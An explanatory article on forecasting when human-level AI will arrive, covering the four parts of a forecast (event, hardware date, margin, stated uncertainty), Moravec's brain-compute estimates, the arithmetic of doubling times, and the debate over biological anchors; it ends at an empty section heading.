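# Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI by adding a margin to a hardware date

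## What a forecast of AI's arrival date contains

At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, published a blog post titled *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. In it, he plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and extended the trend to about 2030. He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold back AI any longer, and he put the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) at about 2025.

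A human-level machine intelligence is a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical person, and its arrival date is the year the first one exists. Many forecasters estimate how much computing the human brain does, project when a reasonably priced computer will do as much, and then add some years for developing the software. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, a group that builds quantitative forecasts of AI progress, credits Legg, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with pioneering this method.

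A forecast of this kind has four parts: the event, the hardware date, the margin (the years added to that date) and the stated uncertainty. Forecasters often publish only a single year, so readers have to guess the rest. The margin is the hardest part to guess because people add years for different reasons.

### The event

Forecasters have used "human-level" to describe very different machines. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg described a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do". That description is clear enough for conversation, but it is hard to check whether a machine meets it.

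Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, proposed defining human-level AI as a machine that can do 95 per cent of the occupations on the US government's list. It must do each one at least as well as the median paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. He suggested that someone interested in the job market might instead ask for 70 per cent of occupations, a year of training and a cost no higher than a human worker's. Someone worried about losing control of AI might consider only jobs such as AI research and computer security, require the skill of a worker at the 90th percentile, and ignore the cost.

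A forecast should be especially clear about cost. *Human-Level AI* (AI Impacts, 2014), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasts, distinguishes a machine that can reproduce a person's work at any price from one that can do so at a person's price. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) observes that people often imagine the two arriving together. The more expensive machine could plausibly come years earlier.

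Suppose a forecaster expects the first machine that can do a typical office worker's job to arrive in 2040 and to cost a hundred times the worker's salary to run. If running costs then fall tenfold every five years, they will match the salary in 2050. With the same beliefs, the forecaster can publish either 2040 or 2050, depending on whether "human-level" requires the machine to cost no more than the worker.

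Real forecasts move in the same way. Legg has since split his event in two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He sees a 50 percent chance that by 2028 there will be an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. An agent that covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

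In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all human labour could be automated by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by staff, cites this 69-year gap as evidence of how much definitions matter. The two events sound nearly alike, so it is hard to believe that the whole gap reflects a considered view about technology. The review also reports that changing how a survey frames the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

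The event also includes any condition the forecaster attaches. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects governments to slow AI down would therefore expect later dates than the group's, even if they agree with it about the technology.

### The hardware date

The hardware date is the year when a computer of a stated price is projected to match an estimate of the brain's computing power. The projection assumes that the computing power available at that price grows exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each equal period. The doubling time is how long it takes to double.

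Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months. A dollar then buys four times as much after three years, about a thousand times as much after fifteen, and about a million times as much after thirty. Forecasters usually count this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. At this pace, each order of magnitude takes about five years.

Forecasters who use different quantities in the arithmetic get different dates. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, compared a forecaster who waits for brain-equivalent hardware at $1,000 with one who will accept it at $1 million. The prices differ by three orders of magnitude, and she put the difference in the date at around fifteen years. Muehlhauser noted that estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by many orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude moves the date by five years if the doubling time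 is eighteen months, or by ten if it is three years.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) class Moore's law, the long-running trend in the growth of computing hardware, as a non-causal model. Forecasters can extend the trend without knowing what drives it. They call the model highly successful, but such a model gives little warning of when it will stop working.

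Newer forecasts often replace computing power with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a laboratory uses four times as much computing power as before, and its new algorithms need half as much to reach the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a weakness in this definition. Calling one algorithm twice as efficient as another requires deciding what counts as "the same result", and that takes a measure of capability.

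### The stated uncertainty

A probability distribution over dates spreads 100 per cent of a forecaster's belief across the years in which human-level AI might arrive. For example, a forecaster might divide her belief into ten slices of 10 per cent and place them on 2029, 2031, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2040, 2047, 2060 and 2100.

Her 10th percentile is 2029, meaning she thinks there is a 10% chance that the event happens by the end of that year. Her 90th percentile is 2060. Her 50th percentile, or median, is 2034, so she thinks the event is as likely to come after that year as by the end of it. The mode is the single most likely year, 2031, where she has put two slices. The mean is the average year across all ten slices, 2044.

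A person with one set of beliefs can therefore truthfully give 2031 (her mode), 2034 (her median) or 2044 (her mean) as her forecast. These dates differ because her distribution has a long late tail. Moving the last slice of probability from 2100 to 2200 would raise her mean to 2054 without changing her mode or median. If she put that slice on "never", she would have no mean to report, but she would still have a median.

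These forecasts often have long late tails, partly because the event cannot happen before today but can always happen later. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow over time, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a forecast for an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. He put his 10th percentile at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085, which is more than fifty years after the median, compared with five years between the 10th percentile and the median.

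Researchers often ask survey respondents for percentiles directly. In Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person, a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A few very distant dates can make the mean answer much later than the median. In Muehlhauser's figures for one group in that survey, drawn from the hundred most cited living AI scientists, the median answer for the 50% date was 2050 and the mean was 2072.

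Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median has misled readers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. When the team began writing, the scenario's pace matched the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median had moved later by publication, Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but the team still thought the scenario's timing was close to the most likely. Several newspapers then compared that old most likely year with a median from the group's newer model and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected them. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but the newspapers had measured the delay from the wrong starting point.

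A median date also leaves even odds that AGI will not have arrived by then. Legg told Patel that he gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, and added that he would not be surprised if 2028 passed without it. In 2009 he had given 2028 as his mean. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median normally falls before the mean, so his forecast may have moved slightly later even though the year he gave stayed the same.

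### Three kinds of margin

A margin is any number of years, positive or negative, that someone adds to a projected date for any reason. Three of those reasons are worth distinguishing.

A software allowance is an estimate of how long the remaining research will take once the hardware exists. Similarly, if kitchen units arrive on the first of March and take two weeks to fit, a builder promises the kitchen for the middle of the month. Leaving out the fitting time would make the date wrong. AI forecasters have no comparable schedule to consult. In Grace's outline of the standard method, the forecaster guesses the software time and adds it on, and Muehlhauser wrote that every such "fudge factor" he had seen seemed to come from the gut.

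A bias correction offsets a measured tendency of similar forecasts to be too early or too late. The builder's client looks up his last ten kitchens and finds that he finished them three weeks late on average, so she tentatively plans for the first week of April. She needs the record of those kitchens, but no theory of what will go wrong this time. Lifland made a rather loose version of this correction in 2021, when he leaned towards later dates on the heuristic that people drawn to AI and AI safety are biased towards, or selected for, early ones. He had a plausible direction for the bias but, as far as his account shows, had not measured its size.

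A safety margin is a deliberate shift away from the best estimate, made because an error in one direction would be worse than an error in the other. A traveller who estimates that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes leaves home thirty-five minutes before her train, because missing it would be much worse than waiting fifteen minutes on the platform.

A software allowance and a bias correction both change what a person believes about the date, while a safety margin changes only what she does. The direction of the safety margin depends on what she stands to lose, so two people who agree completely about the forecast can need margins in opposite directions. Somebody preparing for the dangers of human-level machine intelligence loses most if it arrives before she is ready, so she should plan for an earlier date than the forecast. An investor who needs revenue from such machines to repay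 a loan loses most if they arrive late, so he should plan for a later one.

Suppose a forecaster has a hardware date of 2030, allows eight years for software, and adds two more because similar forecasts have been too early. Her best estimate is 2040. A planner who accepts that estimate might still want precautions in place by 2032. If the forecaster has published her percentiles, he can choose that deadline by deciding how large a chance of being caught unprepared he will tolerate. But he should not tell people that he expects human-level AI in 2032.

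Published forecasts seldom label the margin, and a safety margin can be hidden in another assumption. Grace suspected that this happened with hardware prices. Forecasters often seemed to choose a very low price, such as $1,000, to be "conservative", so that their audience could be confident somebody would build the machine once it was that cheap. This is a sensible way to find a date by which the hardware will surely be affordable, but the date is too late to serve as a central estimate, because many organisations would pay $1 million.

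### Who makes these forecasts, and who uses them

Most early forecasts came from individuals working alone. Now research groups such as the AI Futures Project publish models and revise them as evidence comes in. Academics survey thousands of AI researchers at a time, and prediction markets provide running estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel that answers questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with a strong record in forecasting other things.

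Muehlhauser wrote for a funder deciding how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues address government officials first, and then research funders, academics and AI companies. They point out that two decision-makers, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may accept the same forecasts but reach different conclusions because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

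## Calculating when computers match the brain, and what that date shows

A forecaster can calculate the hardware date in one line:

hardware date = start year + doubling time × log₂(required power ÷ present power)

The required power is the estimate of the brain's operations per second, and the present power is what the chosen price buys in the start year. The base-2 logarithm of their ratio is the number of doublings needed to get from the present power to the required power. If matching the brain takes eight times the power that price buys in the start year, log₂(8) is 3, so computers at that price are forecast to match the brain three doubling times later.

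Suppose that a $1,000 computer performed a billion (10⁹) operations per second in 2000, and that matching the brain takes ten trillion (10¹³). The gap is a factor of 10,000, which takes 13.3 doublings to close. At eighteen months per doubling, that is about twenty years, so the hardware date is about 2020. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ operations per second instead, the gap takes 23.3 doublings to close and the date is about 2035. If 10¹³ is right but computing power doubles only every two years, the date is about 2027.

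A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by the same number of years, however large the gap between computers and the brain. An error in the doubling time moves the date more when the gap is larger, because the error recurs at every doubling. A six-month error moves it by less than seven years over 13.3 doublings, but by nearly twelve over 23.3.

### Estimating the brain's operations

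Moravec made one of the best-known estimates in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In the revision, he began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina better than most of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do a comparable job, so he could use it to estimate how many computer instructions do the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

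The retina detects edges and movement. Moravec estimated that it handles about ten images a second and makes a million detections in each. A robot vision program uses about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

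Moravec's 1988 figure was 10¹³. He explained the change in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the book he had scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, and he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. On the 1998 paper's round figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Scaling by count alone would give 10¹² and scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴, a difference of ten years in the hardware date if computing power doubles every eighteen months. A later version of the argument, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, uses weight. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's 0.02 grams of circuitry, and Moravec again rounded the result to 10¹⁴.

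Moravec checked his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only one part in 3,000, the same reasoning would put the brain at about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

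Moravec also used memory to check his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits his estimate. However, he had to guess how much each synapse stores, and he listed some machines with more memory per MIPS than the ratio and others with less.

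All of these figures are for a program that does the brain's job efficiently. They allow about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. He assumed that software could reproduce the combined work of a group of a thousand neurons without copying each one.

Counting signals at every synapse gives a much larger number. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2021) puts the top rate of a typical neuron at about 200 pulses a second. Multiplying that by 100 trillion synapses gives 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second, which is also the figure he attributes to Ray Kurzweil. It overstates the brain's activity, since most neurons fire far more slowly most of the time.

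Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy compared several ways of estimating how much computing power it takes to match the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that it would take more than 10²¹. According to Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, also from Open Philanthropy, uses 10¹⁶ as the figure for the brain.

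The table puts each figure into the example above, with 10⁹ operations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and a doubling every eighteen months.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Hardware date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1988 book | 10¹³ | 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2025 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2030 |
| Cotra's model, as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives it | 10¹⁶ | 2035 |
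| Kurzweil, as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives it | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2036 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10 per cent likely to fall short | 10²¹ | 2060 |

Carlsmith's two rows come from one person's beliefs and lie thirty years apart.

### The price and the trend

In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave two hardware dates for a computer capable of 10¹³ operations per second. If the trend continued, it would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. The prices differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, and the dates by about twenty years, so he was assuming a doubling time of about eighteen months.

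By 1998 he was arguing for the lower price. The largest supercomputers then cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his new figure for the brain. He expected their successors to pass that figure within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate a person when people were plentiful and cheap. Scientists wanted supercomputers for physical simulations that nothing else could run. He wrote that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

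Assuming a price of $1,000 gives a late date for the first such machine, as do the low prices Grace noticed in other forecasts. Moravec himself pointed out that engineers can copy what one robot has learned into any number of others, so a company that expected to sell millions of copies might pay $20 million for the computer that produced the original.

He also had to choose a doubling time. By his account, the time it took computing power per dollar to double had fallen from two years after the Second World War to eighteen months in the 1980s and twelve months in the late 1990s. From those rates he projected that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

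The date the formula gives depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. In his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) mentioned a new Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. A laptop at that price would match the brain in about 2017 if speed doubled every year, in 2025 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2034 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's "before 2030" is therefore a cautious reading of the trend, since the fastest rate he reported would put the date more than a decade earlier. Kurzweil's date requires something close to that fastest rate. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil forecast 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023, and reaching that from the same laptop takes a doubling about every eleven months.

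Moravec spent much of the paper on whether the trend could last. He recalled that experienced engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their limits. The smallest features were about three micrometres wide, not much more than the wavelength of the light that manufacturers used to print them, and heat, stray charge and interference between wires were all getting worse. Progress then sped up. The industry already had solutions in its research laboratories and paid to develop them when it had to. Similar warnings appeared in 1996. He expected these to be wrong too, and he expected quantum devices to take over as conventional transistors became too small to work.

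His history shows that experts can mistake an engineering problem for a physical limit, but not that the next limit will be overcome. The forecast depends on about three more decades of growth.

Yudkowsky raised a different worry about long extrapolations. Kurzweil expected that a $1,000 computer would match a brain in 2023 and have ten billion times a brain's power by 2049. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would continue unchanged for decades after machines became as intelligent as the people improving the chips, since such machines could think thousands of times faster. Kurzweil replied that the machines' faster research was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, because human researchers had produced the trend and he saw no reason for it to stay the same once much faster researchers took over. His objection applies to forecasts of what happens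 after human-level AI, not to the earlier part of the graph.

### What Moravec predicted

The date when computers match the brain's computing power is different from the date when human-level AI arrives, and people disagree about whether Moravec treated them as the same. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec in 1988 projecting strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". This Moravec reasons that supercomputers will then perform 10¹³ operations per second, as the brain does, so strong AI should arrive at about that time.

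Several readers objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the sentence from *Mind Children* about the $10 million and $1,000 computers, which seemed to be the source of the claim and gave dates only for hardware. From the surrounding text, Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found forecasts of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years (2028) and of machines surpassing people in every important way within fifty (2038). He found no earlier or more precise forecast of human-level AI.

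The pseudonymous writer gwern made a similar point about the 1998 paper. Moravec had projected cheap hardware for the 2020s, and only his most aggressive trend line reached it as early as 2020 or 2021. He had also treated the hardware as a precondition for serious work, without saying how long that work would take. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his forecast in the decade between the two texts because it was starting to look unlikely, so the 1998 paper could not show what he had believed in 1988.

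That is fair, but Kokotajlo's finding comes from the 1988 book, and readers closer to the time also remembered late dates. Elon University's database of predictions lists a 1995 *Wired* article whose headline gives 2040 as the date by which robots will be as smart as people. In a mailing-list exchange of August 2000, the writer Damien Broderick recalled the date as 2030 in *Mind Children* and 2040 in Moravec's next book, *Robot*, and wondered whether Moravec had moved it to 2050 in a new BBC interview. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC*, did not dispute the 2030 date. He joked that he had moved his own estimate from 2030 to 2020 to 2010, so the changes balanced out.

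The later reading is better supported. In 1998 Moravec expected cheap brain-equivalent hardware before 2030, but he expected machines to overtake people's strongest abilities, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, "within another half century", or by about 2048. The summary at the head of his 1999 article says that robots with 10¹⁴-instruction brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He had left a gap of up to twenty years between the hardware and the intelligence, which serves as a software allowance, though he did not label it as one.

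Moravec (1998) warned in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run, and promised a corrected projection in a future book.

### Why matching the brain might not matter

Yudkowsky's argument survives the mistake about Moravec, because it applies to anyone who derives an arrival date from the brain's computing power. He begins by listing what arrival depends on:

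- the computing power available, which grows steadily and is easy to graph;
- what researchers know about intelligence and algorithms, which also grows but is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power it takes to build human-level AI with a given amount of knowledge, about which almost nobody knows anything.

Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the knowledge available then, and R(K) the computing power that researchers with knowledge K would need to build human-level AI. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when H(t) is at least R(K(t)). The hardware date is the year when H(t) reaches B, the brain's computing power. The two years coincide only if R(K(t)) happens to equal B at the time.

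In the earlier example, $1,000 buys 10⁹ operations per second in 2000, and this amount doubles every eighteen months. Suppose that researchers with the knowledge of 2000 would have needed 10²⁰ operations per second for human-level AI, and that new ideas halve this requirement every eighteen months. The computing power that $1,000 buys then meets the requirement in about 2027, at roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If new ideas halve the requirement only every three years, the two meet in about 2037. They also meet in about 2037 if the requirement halves every eighteen months but starts at 10²⁴. The hardware date, when $1,000 buys the brain's 10¹³ operations per second, is 2020 in all three cases, and the brain figure is not used to calculate any of the later dates.

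Yudkowsky illustrates the point with his joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if people knew the law to be exactly true, they would know only that the danger was growing. They could not work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

A defender of the brain comparison can answer that B is a sensible guess for R, because nature has built a general intelligence with that much computing power and engineers should manage with about the same. Yudkowsky expects that in principle they could manage with far less. Neurons are slow, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain completes any quick perceptual task in at most about 100 consecutive steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous amount in parallel. A fast chip can carry out many parallel steps one after another,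 but a slow parallel machine cannot generally imitate a long sequence. Synapses are also noisy, so the brain uses many of them for exact arithmetic that a few transistors could do.

He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy to compute. This is weaker support than the point about speed, because it concerns the energy each operation uses, not how many operations intelligence requires. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, also disputed the physics, as he thought the brain was already close to the limits that apply to any practical conventional computer.

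Even if an ideal design would need much less computing power than a brain, researchers may not find it for a long time. Their first working design might be so wasteful that it needs far more. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the compromise of treating B as the middle of a wide range. He sees no reason to think the true requirement is equally likely to fall above or below it.

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that the same argument fails when applied to energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either of them turns computation into thought.

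Yudkowsky thinks that choosing another biological quantity does not help. In about 2006 someone online tried to correct Moravec by counting the computation evolution had used to design the brain, and arrived at roughly 10⁴³ operations. A computer doing 10¹³ operations per second would need 10³⁰ seconds to perform them. The correction addresses a real omission, since building a mind may take far more computation than running one. But engineers are no more likely to search as evolution did than to compute as neurons do. Cotra's model corrects the same omission by estimating the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and Yudkowsky objects to it on the same grounds.

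In the 1998 paper, Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into each robot. But his hardware date is for the computer that runs the mind, not the one that trains it. If the training computer is the bottleneck and its owner has the same budget, the 1,000-fold difference delays the date by about ten doublings, or fifteen years if each doubling takes eighteen months.

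### The case for computing power

The comparison with electricity works well against someone whose only evidence is that the brain uses a certain amount of computation, but less well against someone who can show that machines become more capable as their computing power grows. Moravec (1998) thought he could show this, and wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of *Robot*, that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines.

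Some of his evidence came from robot vision. With 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line on a mottled background. With 10 MIPS it could track a complex grey patch, as smart bombs did, and with 100 it could follow a road. He judged 1,000 MIPS adequate for a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. Programs that read text had also improved with computing power. When ordinary computers had about 10 MIPS, engineers hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

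Moravec also attributed AI's disappointing progress between 1960 and 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful over that period, but AI researchers kept working with about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank, the number of research groups grew, and they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception, with programs improving throughout because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec saw long-stalled projects begin to succeed.

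This supports a link between hardware and ability, but it barely tests the figure for the brain's computing power. By Moravec's conversion, a 100-MIPS robot had the mental power of a housefly, which someone could check by testing whether such a robot sees and moves as well as a fly. Yudkowsky argues similarly in the dialogue that if matching an animal's computing power made its abilities easy to reproduce, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility. The comparison with a fly is hard to judge either way, because a robot that follows roads does something no fly does.

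Carl Shulman, who has long studied AI forecasting, gave a more general defence of focusing on computing power in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. AI progress depends on computing power, research labour and time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, so on plausible ways of dividing the credit, growth in computing power has contributed more to progress than growth in labour. Shulman concluded that forecasters should model all three but give computing power the most attention.

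Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, thought Shulman had overlooked algorithms. She argued that even a constant number of researchers would keep finding better methods every year. She asked whether the standard search method of older chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with any reasonable advantage in computing power, or whether scaling up ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could ever rival the language model GPT-3. Shulman accepted that if computing power and labour always rose together, their history could not show which mattered more. But he replied that experiments running old and new programs on old and new machines could separate their effects, and that those he knew of tended to show hardware contributing more to progress.

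In one such experiment, Christiano compared the chess program Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. With Stockfish 8, someone could have won in 1995 while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. By that measure, hardware had contributed several times as much as software. But Christiano added that software contributed more if the goal is to play as well as programs did in 2015. The old software could not make good use of large amounts of computing power, so almost no amount would have been enough.

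Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested how both results could hold. Each algorithm has a range in which extra computing power improves its performance, and beyond that range the gains dwindle. A new algorithm mainly extends the range, so performance keeps rising with the hardware. If researchers have always found the next algorithm soon after they had enough computing power to run it, hardware will appear to have driven progress, even though progress would have stopped without the new algorithms.

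Shulman's argument and Xu's explanation give a forecaster good reason to track computing power, but they do not show how much of it human-level AI requires. Someone can be right that capability rises with hardware without knowing whether human level is at 10¹³ operations per second or 10²⁰.

### A bound instead of a date

The brain's estimated computing power may still be useful as an upper limit on what human-level AI needs. In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation at least gives a "soft upper bound", an amount of computing power that would probably be enough. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the imagined design would work at all, which he thinks is probably false of the neural networks the calculation described.

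The character then points out that Yudkowsky was inconsistent in also calling the organisation's forecast, with its median of 2050, predictably too late. If the design behind the forecast would work, the estimate is an upper bound and better methods should bring the date forward. If the design would not work, the true date might be later than 2050, and Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the forecast too late. He concedes that "there's some justice to that" and restates his position as two separate claims. The first is that the biological method provides very little information about dates, and the second is that his own view of AI, which does not rely on that method, implies an earlier date.

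In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, objected that Yudkowsky gave the impression that Cotra's report assumes transformative AI will come from the machine learning methods of the day. He distinguished bounding the date from pinpointing it. A method can be wrong about how engineers will build the machine and still help to bound how long they are likely to take.

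David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as davidad, saw a narrower use for such limits. Many well-read people expect human-level AI in 2100 or later because they assume that it needs at least the brain's computing power and that such hardware is very far off. A careful estimate can show them that the hardware is much closer than they think. Dalrymple agreed with Yudkowsky that people who are already properly uncertain about how much computing power AI will need learn very little from the estimate. Another commenter, ESRogs, thought this too dismissive. A forecaster who knows the brain's figure still has to estimate how efficiently machines will use computation compared with brains, but she can study that by comparing machines and people on many tasks and tracking how their relative efficiency changes.

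An upper bound on the computing power that AI requires is not an upper bound on its arrival date. Suppose Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough with the right software. By the year $1,000 buys that much, hardware at that price has probably stopped being the obstacle. Human-level AI could come earlier if somebody pays more for the computer or finds a more efficient design than the brain's. It could also come decades later if nobody has written the software. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, therefore discussed how to create the software separately, after covering the brain's processing power and the hardware date. He still concluded that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

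A long wait for software would also mean that more computing power is available when human-level AI arrives. Foresight Institute raised the possibility that researchers discover the missing idea only when the computing power to run a human-level mind is already cheap and plentiful. In the earlier example, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2020 if the brain's figure is 10¹³. If the software takes another fifteen years and the trend holds, $1,000 buys a thousand brains' worth by then.

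## Choosing how many years to add

The fifteen-year wait for software in that example was invented. Some real forecasters have converted a possible error in the brain estimate into years. Others have guessed how long the software will take, assigned probabilities to a range of dates, or looked at how late other projects finished.

### Turning an error in the brain estimate into years

If a forecaster's estimate of the brain's computing power is too low, computers need extra time to make up the difference:

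extra years = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

In 2000, Kurzweil defended his forecast after a sceptic suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he thought. He answered that underestimating the brain's complexity by a factor of a thousand would delay the forecast date by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six. These figures assume that computing power doubles every ten or eleven months. If it doubles every eighteen months, the same errors would add about fifteen, thirty and forty-five years.

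The imaginary Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes the same defence. He claims that two errors of an order of magnitude in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. That is right for a yearly doubling, but with the eighteen-month doubling time behind the real Moravec's 1988 dates, the shift would be ten years.

Bostrom considered adding years because he had assumed that a simulated brain needed to track the timing of signals only to within ten milliseconds. If it needed to track them to within one, the computing requirement would rise tenfold and his later hardware dates would be delayed by three to five years. He decided not to adjust his estimate much, because he thought the other numbers in it were more likely to be too high than too low.

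The number of years to add depends partly on whether the estimate of the computing power required is more likely to be too low or too high. If it is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the hardware date could be five years earlier or five years later, and the middle of the range stays the same. A forecaster who adds five years anyway is adding a safety margin, unless she has some reason to think that the estimate is too low.

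Forecasters can also add too many years by assuming that all the errors point in the same direction. Suppose the figures for the brain and for present computers are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the two errors are independent. They will sometimes partly cancel, so the typical combined error is a factor of about 25. With a doubling every eighteen months, that factor corresponds to seven years, while adding the two errors in full would give ten.

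Anyone can check this arithmetic, and it makes a good case that even large mistakes about the brain would shift a hardware date by only a few years. It doesn't address the other unknowns on Yudkowsky's list, such as how quickly researchers learn to build minds, because nobody has a doubling time that would convert uncertainty about those into a few years.

### Guessing how long the software will take

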